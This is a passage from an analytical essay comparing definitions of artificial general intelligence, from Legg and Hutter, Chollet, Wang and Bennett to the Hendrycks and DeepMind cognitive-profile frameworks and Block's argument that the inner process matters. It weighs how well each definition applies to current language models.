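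This result does not refute the informal definition, but it shows that the mathematics does not determine which environments make up a "wide range", so somebody has to decide that on other grounds. The decision may not matter much for very simple agents, since Legg and Hutter found that natural choices of language rarely changed how those agents ranked. Nobody has shown the same for a person and an LLM. Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score, because the human brain is specialised for human senses. Since the measure cannot place humans, the one undisputed example of general intelligence, it is not much help in deciding whether Astra is another.

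*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor itself as a basis for the definition. An example from the AI researcher François Chollet shows how the principle can fail. A learner knows that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and that 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that everything above zero is true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, although its program is longer. The example shows that preparing for surprises can take more memory than summarising the past. It doesn't refute the principle, because the third point is hand-picked and Legg and Hutter expect the principle to work only on average.

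### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A developer can give a machine almost any skill without making it better at learning. A program that stores enough game situations, with a good move for each, can master a video game by looking up the nearest match, but it will be useless at any other game. Chollet (2019) concludes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task known in advance does not measure intelligence. He cites OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

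This weakens the argument in *Nature* that LLMs have general intelligence because they behave in ways that would be ample evidence of it in a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could probably learn other things. A machine may play well because of how it was programmed or because it was trained on a huge number of examples. If Chollet is right, we need to know how a machine acquired a skill to judge what that skill shows about its intelligence. The machine may still be intelligent, and success at tasks that neither it nor its developers had seen before would be good evidence of that.

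Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, his formula multiplies the skill reached by the difficulty of generalising from practice to the test, and divides by what the system knew beforehand plus what it had to be taught. Slightly simplified, it reads:

I = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

- **Avg** is the average over all the tasks in a chosen range.
- **ω** is the value that the evaluator places on the task, and **θ** is the required level of skill.
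- **C** is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and **p(C)** is its probability. Σ adds up all such courses.
- **GD**, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has the system's initial state and the simplest program that handles the training examples.
- **P**, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
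- **E**, for experience, is the relevant information that was new to the system during training, relative to the length of the solution.

He measures GD, P and E by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. Invented numbers can still show how the formula works. Suppose two learners are certain to reach the required skill, with ω and θ both set to 1. Both start with a tenth of the solution (P = 0.1) and face the same difficulty (GD = 0.6). The fast learner absorbs everything useful in one pass through the lessons (E = 0.3), while the slow one needs three passes (E = 0.9):

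- Fast learner: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5
- Slow learner: 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.6

They are equally skilled, but the fast learner scores two and a half times as high. A machine with the whole solution built in would face no difficulty, so its GD and its score would both be 0.

The formula counts only relevant information against a learner, so it only partly supports Joscha Bach's complaint that LLMs train on the entire internet. When an LLM faces a new kind of puzzle, having seen thousands of similar ones lowers its score, but having read about medieval farming has almost no effect.

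Chollet does not believe in one scale for all possible minds. People are almost perfect at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest. He concludes that human intelligence is specialised, and that a measure of human-like intelligence should give weight only to tasks that matter to people. That is sensible, but someone has to choose the tasks and set the weight ω for each. Defining intelligence as learning does not remove this problem, which the competence view also had.

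It is also unclear which part of a modern AI system the formula applies to. Chollet separates the intelligent system, which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, which carries out the task and has no intelligence. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a procedure for training neural networks, and the finished network is the skill program. On that reading, any intelligence belongs to OpenAI's training process rather than to Astra. But his intelligent systems also include a program that looks at an unfamiliar puzzle and writes a solution for it. Fable did something like this when it read the code of Mollick's keyboard and wrote six games for it. A trained model can therefore count as the intelligent system, with everything in its weights counted as prior knowledge.

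He wants his definition mainly to guide research and does not present it as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, who applied Carnap's standards to definitions of intelligence, describes intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", in the 1995 wording that Legg and Hutter quote. Insufficient knowledge means that the system will face situations for which it has no ready answer, and insufficient resources mean that it has to act before it has considered everything, whereas AIXI has unlimited time to compute.

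A restaurant cook works under both conditions on a bad evening. The cream has not arrived, six orders are waiting, and she has no time to go through every recipe without cream. She tries yoghurt instead, and the next day she remembers whether it curdled.

On this definition AIXI is not intelligent, because it never runs short of resources. A table that lists a good reply to every possible situation would not qualify either, because it never lacks knowledge. Legg and Hutter accept such a table as intelligent if it performs well enough, and they call the mention of limited resources in definitions like Wang's "superfluous, or wrong". Leike and Hutter have since proved that a table can do very well on a version of the measure that gives later rewards less and less weight. The table only has to store AIXI's moves up to the point where the remaining rewards hardly matter.

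Wang's definition also conflicts with the demand for perfect reliability. A system that lacks knowledge has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. If a machine never made a mistake, the most likely reason would be that its tasks had not put it in the situation Wang describes.

The definition does not require any particular design. Wang built a system called NARS, which *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) describes as reasoning from incomplete evidence and revising its knowledge as new information arrives, without fixed axioms. A neural network that coped with the same shortages would also meet the definition. Whether an LLM meets it depends on what counts as adapting. An LLM can change its approach within a conversation, and its harness may keep notes for later, but its weights do not change. Wang's definition does not specify where the change must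 happen or how long it must last.

### The machine as a scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University thinks that Legg, Hutter and Chollet mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. What a program achieves also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment that determines whether it has succeeded. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland connected mind and body. Leike and Hutter's work partly supports him, since the same agent can rank near the top or near the bottom depending on the machine that interprets the programs.

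The argument shows that software needs some physical form and that the form matters, but not that general intelligence needs arms, legs or a childhood. An LLM in a data centre also has hardware, inputs and outputs, so it has a body in this minimal sense.

Bennett's own definition compares whole systems, including body, environment and goals. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes all the tasks that the other completes, and others too. This removes the need for weights, but the result now depends on what counts as completing a task. In the toy case, if completing a task means earning at least half the reward, the generalist completes A, B and C and the specialist only A, so the generalist is more adaptable whatever the weights are. If it means earning the full reward, the generalist completes none of the tasks and the specialist is more adaptable.

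Many pairs of agents also can't be ranked, because each can do something that the other can't. Examples are a plumber who can't program and a programmer who can't fix a boiler, or a person and an LLM. But Bennett requires an AGI to adapt "at least as generally as a human scientist". Taken strictly, this means that an AGI must be able to complete every task that the scientist can, a test that human scientists would fail against one another. He probably means a comparable range of tasks, but comparing ranges requires counting tasks and deciding how much weight to give each one.

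His artificial scientist can prioritise, plan and carry out useful experiments. He argues that this requires autonomy, motives, an ability to learn cause and effect, and a balance between trying new things and using what it already knows. Few people work as scientists, so the equal-treatment test rules out requiring a general intelligence to do that job. The test still permits requiring it to learn by experiment, since people do this in everyday life, for example when they leave the salt out of a dish to see what happens.

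The requirement that a system explore is well supported, since the AIXI that does nothing is stuck because it never tries anything else. The requirement that a system have motives is harder to derive, because in Legg and Hutter's model the reward comes from outside, and an agent can adapt well to a goal that someone else has chosen.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey from August 2026, more modestly defines an AI scientist as a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, and revises its theories with "a specified degree of autonomy". A system can therefore qualify with some human direction, and without a laboratory, since its experiments may take place entirely on a computer. The survey still rates human scientists higher on flexibility, practical feel for experiments, and the ability to pick questions that are important and not merely tractable. Flexibility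 and the choice of questions are central to Bennett's standard, so on this evidence AI had not met it by the month before Astra's release.

### What the definitions entail

The table gives only what follows from each definition.

| Property | Legg and Hutter | Chollet | Wang | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Use of past events within one environment | Learning within a task; nothing need carry over to the next | Enough to adapt; no set duration | Enough to build on earlier experiments |
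| Efficiency | Quick learning from data; no limit on computing | Little prior knowledge and experience; no limit on computing or energy | Coping with limited knowledge, time and computing; no set level | Economy with data and energy where the tasks limit them |
| Reliability | Good results on average | Good average skill, reached in most courses of training | Some errors are unavoidable | Completing the tasks; no set error rate |
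| Body | Only channels for input and output | Only channels for input and output | An environment, but no particular body | Some physical form, not necessarily a robot |
| Economic value | None | None, unless the evaluator puts it into ω | None | None |

The memory requirement in the first column comes from cases such as a game in which the agent earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. An agent that cannot consider its last action will miss the pattern. But in the model, the agent receives its complete history at every turn, so it makes no difference whether the record is in the agent's weights or in a notebook. Brockman's scratchpad would be enough if the system could use its contents.

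The same game shows why Legg and Hutter's measure gives quick learners higher scores even though it doesn't limit computation. The reward halves with every round, so an agent that repeats one action for ten rounds before it tries alternating has already lost all but about a thousandth of the total.

Their measure requires less reliability. An agent that earns full reward half the time and nothing the other half has the same expected reward as one that always earns half. In one of their examples, a questioner gives a player $10 each time he answers "yes", then shoots him on the thirteenth "yes". "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. But reliability matters a great deal in environments where a single mistake eliminates all future reward. Chollet's formula also uses an average to measure skill, but he notes that one could use the minimum instead. A system's skill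 would then equal its worst result, a far stricter requirement that his idea of efficient learning does not imply.

Chollet, Legg and Hutter also hold views that do not follow from their definitions. Chollet recommends giving a system the basic assumptions about objects, agents, numbers and space that humans seem to be born with. This is advice on how to build the system and compare it fairly with people, and his formula would give a higher score to a system that learned equally well without those assumptions. Legg and Hutter point out that a high-scoring machine would have many uses, but its score would be the same if nobody ever used it.

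Bennett predicts that scaled-up models such as GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will". This prediction concerns only one kind of machine, so his definition could still be right even if GPT-4 proved the prediction wrong. The prediction is also hard to test with today's reasoning models, because he classes o3, an early example, as a hybrid of two methods.

The definitions do well on the derivation test. Wang's dates from 1995 and Legg and Hutter's from 2007, before anyone could have designed them to exclude LLMs. Chollet had the failures of game-playing programs in mind, but he traces the idea that intelligence is a general ability to learn back to Turing and the early AI researcher John McCarthy. Bennett's emphasis on data and energy deserves more suspicion, since he wrote when people already commonly complained about how much of both LLMs use. This emphasis follows from his account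 only if the tasks that define general intelligence come with tight limits on data and energy, and he would need a reason for those limits that does not depend on how much LLMs use.

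## The view that AGI must match the human cognitive profile

The competence and adaptation views both leave someone to choose which tasks count. A third view takes its list of required abilities from psychologists, who have spent more than a century mapping people's mental abilities. On this view, an AGI must have all of them, each at about the level of a capable person. It is judged by its cognitive profile, which gives a separate score for each ability, and a system that is very weak in one ability falls short however well it does in the others.

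### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with 32 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the critic Gary Marcus.

"A Definition of AGI" uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory to make "well-educated adult" testable. The theory arranges human abilities in three layers. General intelligence, or *g*, is at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as inferring a rule from examples, are at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

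The scheme comes from factor analysis. Suppose judges mark a hundred cooks on bread, cakes, steak and fish. Cooks who bake good bread tend to bake good cakes, and those who are good with steak tend to be good with fish. The link between bread and steak is weaker, but cooks who are above average at one dish still tend to be above average at the others. Factor analysis is a mathematical method for finding a few hidden variables, called factors, that would produce such a pattern. Here it might find one factor for baking, one for frying and a general one above both. The method uses only the marks, so people have to decide what each factor means.

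In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on very different kinds, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, as the explanation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Independently designed sets of tests yield almost the same general factor, and this factor predicts school results, job performance and health.

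Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten components and give each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% means AGI.

| Component (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
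| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarising the end of a story from yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
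| Auditory processing | Telling whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly choosing the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Accepting the list settles several of the disputed properties. An AGI needs lasting memory, and it needs some reliability, since avoiding invented facts is worth 4%. It does not need to move or feel, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want to measure the mind and leave out the quality of its sensors and limbs. It does not need to make money either, since a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. The list includes planning but doesn't require the system to have its own goals, and it sets no limit on training data.

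The totals are estimates because the definition describes tasks but does not prescribe a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, and two graders may disagree. The totals are also old. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so readers can infer little about Astra or Fable from the 57%.

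Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, expects AI to gain the remaining points soon. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) read the score as "halfway to AGI" and expected mostly ordinary research and engineering to supply the other half. Khoja gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. Calling the score "halfway" assumes that the remaining points are about as hard to gain as the first ones, which the scoring does not guarantee.

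### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, object in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that earlier efforts, such as the Hendrycks definition, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with real people. Their own list of abilities draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind as well as test scores.

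Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several basic faculties together.

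Both lists draw on research into human cognition, but they disagree about what to include. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed but do not count it as a faculty, because it also depends on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and his co-authors give it a tenth of the total score. The Burnell list includes metacognition and executive functions, neither of which has its own component in the Hendrycks definition. These faculties come close to what Fable lacked in Mollick's trial, such as knowing when to stop.

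DeepMind's procedure has three stages:

1. **Test the system** on many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, an outside party should check them, and developers should keep them private so that no model can train on the answers.
2. **Test people** on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma.
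3. **Draw the profile** by calculating, for each faculty, what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The paper illustrates the third stage only with hypothetical systems. Many of the necessary tests did not exist in March 2026. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in testing. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

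Burnell and colleagues only "hypothesize" that the ten faculties capture what a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable. They think it possible, even likely, that some aspects of human cognition do not matter for artificial systems, and they add in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. They say experiments are still needed to determine how a weakness in one faculty affects real work.

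DeepMind insists that a system which lags behind people in any of the ten faculties it lists cannot match the generality of human intelligence. This is nearly true by definition if human generality includes all ten. But such a system could still have general intelligence, just as someone who can't bake can still be a cook. On the evidence so far, the faculties are more plausible as indicators of general intelligence than as necessary parts of it.

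### Why test abilities one at a time

Like the competence view, the profile view starts from humans as the one agreed example of general intelligence. It has an advantage on the derivation test because psychologists compiled its list of requirements to describe people, whereas someone writing a list from scratch can include whatever machines happen to lack. John Carroll's survey of the psychologists' research appeared in 1993, long before LLMs.

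Testing abilities separately also exposes weaknesses that a system can otherwise work around. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model without long-term memory can use its large context window to reread a transcript of yesterday's conversation. They argue that this is slow and expensive, and that it fails when a job requires weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search tool, and the user may never notice how poor its recall is until the model is tested without the tool.

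But a system that uses a workaround is not necessarily defective. By the substitution test, a lookup tool is acceptable if it does the same job. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because the human brain also consists of different modules. They admit that this creates awkward cases. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its searching and not its memory. They would give the human subjects the same tools, which makes the comparison fair but still doesn't test the system's memory.

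### Who would score 100%?

A deaf adult would not score 100% on the Hendrycks tables. She would lose 7% for distinguishing speech sounds, transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm and judging music, and 2% for auditory working memory. She may keep some of the 3% for voice quality if she speaks. With full marks on everything else, she would score between 88% and 91%, below even the 95% in Khoja's forecast. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence, so a bar of 100% fails the equal-treatment test. Hendrycks et al. leave out touch because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors, and that reason would seem to apply to her ears as well.

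Hearing adults have trouble with some of the tasks too. Generating images and short videos is worth 3% of the score, and one of the sample tasks is a video of somebody typing. A person can draw a dog but can't produce a video without equipment, and Burnell and colleagues list native image generation among the abilities that AI systems have and humans do not. The sample questions on general knowledge include one on the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and one on the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and few graduates could answer both.

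Hendrycks and colleagues write that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree alone is not enough. They also say the definition covers abilities that well-educated people frequently have. Both statements can be true, because each ability may be common even if few people have all of them.

One of the sample profiles in DeepMind's version is above the human median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would have such a profile (½ to the tenth power). They are related, so the profile is more common than that. But even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, only about one person in eleven would have it, assuming that the scores follow bell curves. A system that is above the median in every faculty is therefore more evenly gifted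 than most people.

Lowering the bar to, say, 85% wouldn't solve the problem, because a total score doesn't show whether the missing abilities matter. A deaf adult would pass, but so would a system with full marks everywhere except for a zero in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that even a 90% system with that gap would suffer from "a form of 'amnesia'".

### What an average hides

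The total has this problem because it is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one component makes up for a weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and compares the arithmetic mean with stricter means.

A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another has an arithmetic mean of 50. The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two scores, √(90 × 10) = 30. The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18. A system that scored 50 on both would get 50 by all three methods, because the geometric and harmonic means fall below the arithmetic mean only when the scores differ. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero, and the harmonic mean approaches zero as any score does.

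Fourati applied these to the component scores, using the first published total of 58% for GPT-5, which the authors later revised to 57%:

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range from harmonic to arithmetic | 7% | 24% |

Fourati recommends the last row. The low figures show how much GPT-5's total depended on its strong components, but their exact values mean little. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0%. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a millionth of the full score. If he had used a hundredth, the result would be about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the ARC-AGI series, but the scales are unrelated, so the match could be a coincidence.

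The stricter means also depend on how finely one divides the abilities, and a finer division can lower the score. GPT-5 scored about 60% on auditory processing as a whole, but Fourati found that the geometric mean of its scores on the five parts is close to zero, because it scored zero on some of them, such as rhythm.

These means also make the equal-treatment problem worse. A deaf adult who doesn't speak has a zero for auditory processing, so her true geometric mean is also 0%. If Fourati's millionth replaced that zero, she would score about 25% even with full marks on everything that doesn't involve sound.

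Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the criticism. They write that their equal weights are one choice among many, that the total can conceal a critical failure, and that people should report the whole profile alongside it. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower, which is an argument against using an average. A minimum score for each essential ability would fit the comparison better than any mean. The deaf adult could meet this standard if hearing were not on the list, but someone would still have to show which abilities are essential.

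### Differences between people

CHC theory can't show by itself that an ability is necessary for general intelligence, because it is based on factor analysis, which describes how people differ. Every runner in an ordinary race has two legs, so an analysis of why some runners are faster than others will not find a factor for legs, although running depends on them. Factor analysis would also miss an ability that everyone has to the same degree, however essential it was. And an ability on which people differ widely, such as judging musical notes, may be included in CHC theory without being necessary for general intelligence. DeepMind's use of patient studies helps somewhat, since these show what a person can no longer do after losing an ability, though only for human brains.

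The general factor doesn't have to be a single power in the mind, either. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of test scores, which is well established, from *g* as a cause of those scores, which psychologists dispute. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. A general factor in cooking skill could likewise appear because almost every dish needs salt and good timing. Someone who accepts Thomson's explanation can use *g* to predict a person's results without believing there is a single thing that an AGI must have.

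Fourati replies that human abilities depend on one another, so poor working memory, for example, limits reasoning. This is good evidence about people, but it supports a requirement for machines only if their reasoning depends on working memory in the same way, and showing that requires evidence from machines.

### Is there a general factor across AI models?

Researchers have recently run the same kind of analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They usually find a strong general factor:

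- Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one that accounts for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Their sample contained 591 models.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science.

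Krakauer's figure is partly due to models improving at everything over time, which makes all the scores rise together. After he removed this trend, the factor still accounted for 77%.

He also used four of the benchmarks to look for changes over time. The factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the following months, and 64% after reasoning models such as o1 arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But the last figure is based on only four models, and with so few, even unrelated scores would produce a sizeable first factor. He acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

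The cause of the general factor in LLMs is no clearer than the cause of *g* in people. It could arise because models share an architecture and much of their training data, or because companies train them with the same benchmarks in mind. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) presents as a theorem the claim that the factor in LLMs has nothing in common with human *g*, but its formula only lists four possible causes, including training data and architecture, and does not show that there are no others. Krakauer removed the general factor and tested whether the same benchmarks still group together in different periods. The broad divide between reasoning and routine execution persisted, but the close link between competition mathematics and advanced science nearly disappeared.

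The cause of a general factor may not matter much for the definition of AGI, because the factor describes differences among members of a population. If all but one person vanished, there would be no differences left to analyse, but the survivor would be as intelligent as before. Similarly, a set of AI models could show a strong general factor even if all of them were weak, since the factor reflects which models do better than others, not how well any of them does.

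It is also compatible with a gap that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage, and a benchmark on which every model scores zero contributes nothing to a factor analysis. The *Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* concludes from its 75% figure that many popular benchmarks measure largely the same thing, so researchers need separate tests of more basic abilities. That supports the profile view's method of testing, even for people who reject its list of requirements.

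## The view that the inner process matters

The competence and profile views judge a system by what it can do. Many philosophers think that a system, however wide its range of abilities, is intelligent only if the right kind of process produces its behaviour. On this view, two machines could give identical answers to every question and only one of them be intelligent.

### A machine with every conversation on tape

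The best-known argument for this view is Ned Block's, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). By "intelligence" he means the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person cleverer than another. He argues against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. Under that definition, a paralysed person and someone pretending to be stupid both count as intelligent, because they have the capacity even when they don't show it.

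Block describes a machine that has the capacity:

1. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A huge team of programmers records on tape every such conversation in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence.
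4. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on.

The machine would pass any test of an hour or less, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block extends the argument to a robot whose eyes send its brain grids of black and white dots. Only finitely many sequences of these grids are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a good action for each.

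One objection is that the tape would be impossibly long. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains very roughly 10^80 particles. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is disputing a claim about what intelligence is, namely that it is a capacity for sensible replies, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a claim of that kind.

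The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that explodes in this way. Block answers that Dennett has conceded the point, because the amendment puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. Block is right, but the concession is small, because someone who holds the competence view can add "and not by looking everything up" without excluding any machine anyone could build.

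The size of the tape also matters when we ask whether an actual system is intelligent. No real machine could store a tape that large, so one that converses well for an hour, on whatever subject the judge picks, must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. Block's argument therefore gives no reason to think that an LLM works by looking them up.

### What a system's origins tell us

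Chen and colleagues say that we credit other people with intelligence because of their behaviour and should do the same for machines. Tim Maudlin, who used a look-up table to argue against their definition, also rejects this comparison. In his comments at Daily Nous, he argues that we never judge people by behaviour alone, because we also know that they have human brains and, in an exam, that they have no phone. He holds that good answers are evidence of intelligence only if intelligence best explains them, and that judging this depends on everything we know.

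Maudlin draws an analogy with fruit in a grocery. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree, but should no longer trust a glance after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. In the same way, he says, it matters that a large team of engineers built an LLM and that it never grew up or went to school.

Block tells an apparently true story that supports his view. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns about the trick stops thinking of Jones as a genius, although his moves are as good as before.

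Maudlin is right that a machine's origins affect how we should weigh evidence of its intelligence. An LLM has trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so when it produces a good essay on a common topic, it may be echoing other people's intelligence. That explanation is much weaker for Fable's keyboard games, for which Mollick found no public instructions. We can also look for more evidence, as a shopper who distrusts a pear can cut it open. A machine's origins affect how much more evidence we need, but they don't show that this evidence will be negative.

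In reply to another commenter, Maudlin also makes the stronger claim that output alone, however good, could not convince him that a system very unlike a human was intelligent. He cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system with generally good output need not be bigger than the visible universe. But this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Block thinks that attributing intelligence to others means judging that they do something "appropriately similar" to what we do, but he does not require them to process information as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. If psychologists then found that Martian minds process information very differently from ours, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. Block considers the tape machine unintelligent because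 its processing is so elementary, and he says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it with no programmers.

Block's argument rules out one kind of process but does not show that intelligence requires any particular kind. He says only that intelligent processing needs some "richness", perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem-solving, and admits that he wishes he could say more. Anyone who concludes from his argument that LLMs lack intelligence must also show either that LLMs work like his machine or that they lack a process that intelligence requires.

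### "Statistical approximation"

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus try to supply that argument in *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026), a preprint replying to Chen and colleagues. They accuse people who say that AGI has arrived of "conflating increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations with intelligence itself". A longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), appeared in Marcus's newsletter.

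Some proponents of this view argue that benchmarks test narrow skills and that developers can train models specifically for these tests. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. They also cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs that showed people from those that didn't. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

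Their most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often became less confident or withheld judgment, whereas the models tended to give confident ratings even if the input included a statement that the matter was uncertain. The three critics conclude that the models produce what sounds plausible instead of weighing the evidence.

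This difference is real but behavioural, and a test that scored confidence as well as the final rating would have detected it. A model that learned to withhold judgment when people do would pass that test, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not say whether it would then be intelligent or merely a better approximation. They also write that behavioural similarity alone provides "no insight" into whether the underlying processes support judgment or reliable generalisation. That claim is too strong, because good performance on enough new cases can at least rule out a process such as Block's tape.

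Much of the reply objects instead that current systems lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and correct their work. These are claims about what the systems can do, so someone who holds the competence view can take them seriously without mentioning statistics. The critics also cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as part of the original meaning of AGI. But that definition measures only results, so it may support requiring flexibility, but not the right inner process.

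### Causal reasoning, meaning and consciousness

"LLMs don't really understand" can mean that they cannot reason about causes, that their words have no meaning for them, or that they have no experiences. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

**Causal reasoning** is the ability to tell what would happen if something changed. A rattling lid is a good sign that the water in a pan is boiling, but holding the lid still won't stop the boiling. A system that had learned only which things go together might get this wrong. According to a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues think that having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. If so, performance can settle whether a system has such a model, at least when the training data does not answer the questions.

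The linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on words cannot learn their **meaning**, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They imagine a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to the messages of two stranded people until it learns which replies tend to follow which remarks. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person reports that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no idea what to advise because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

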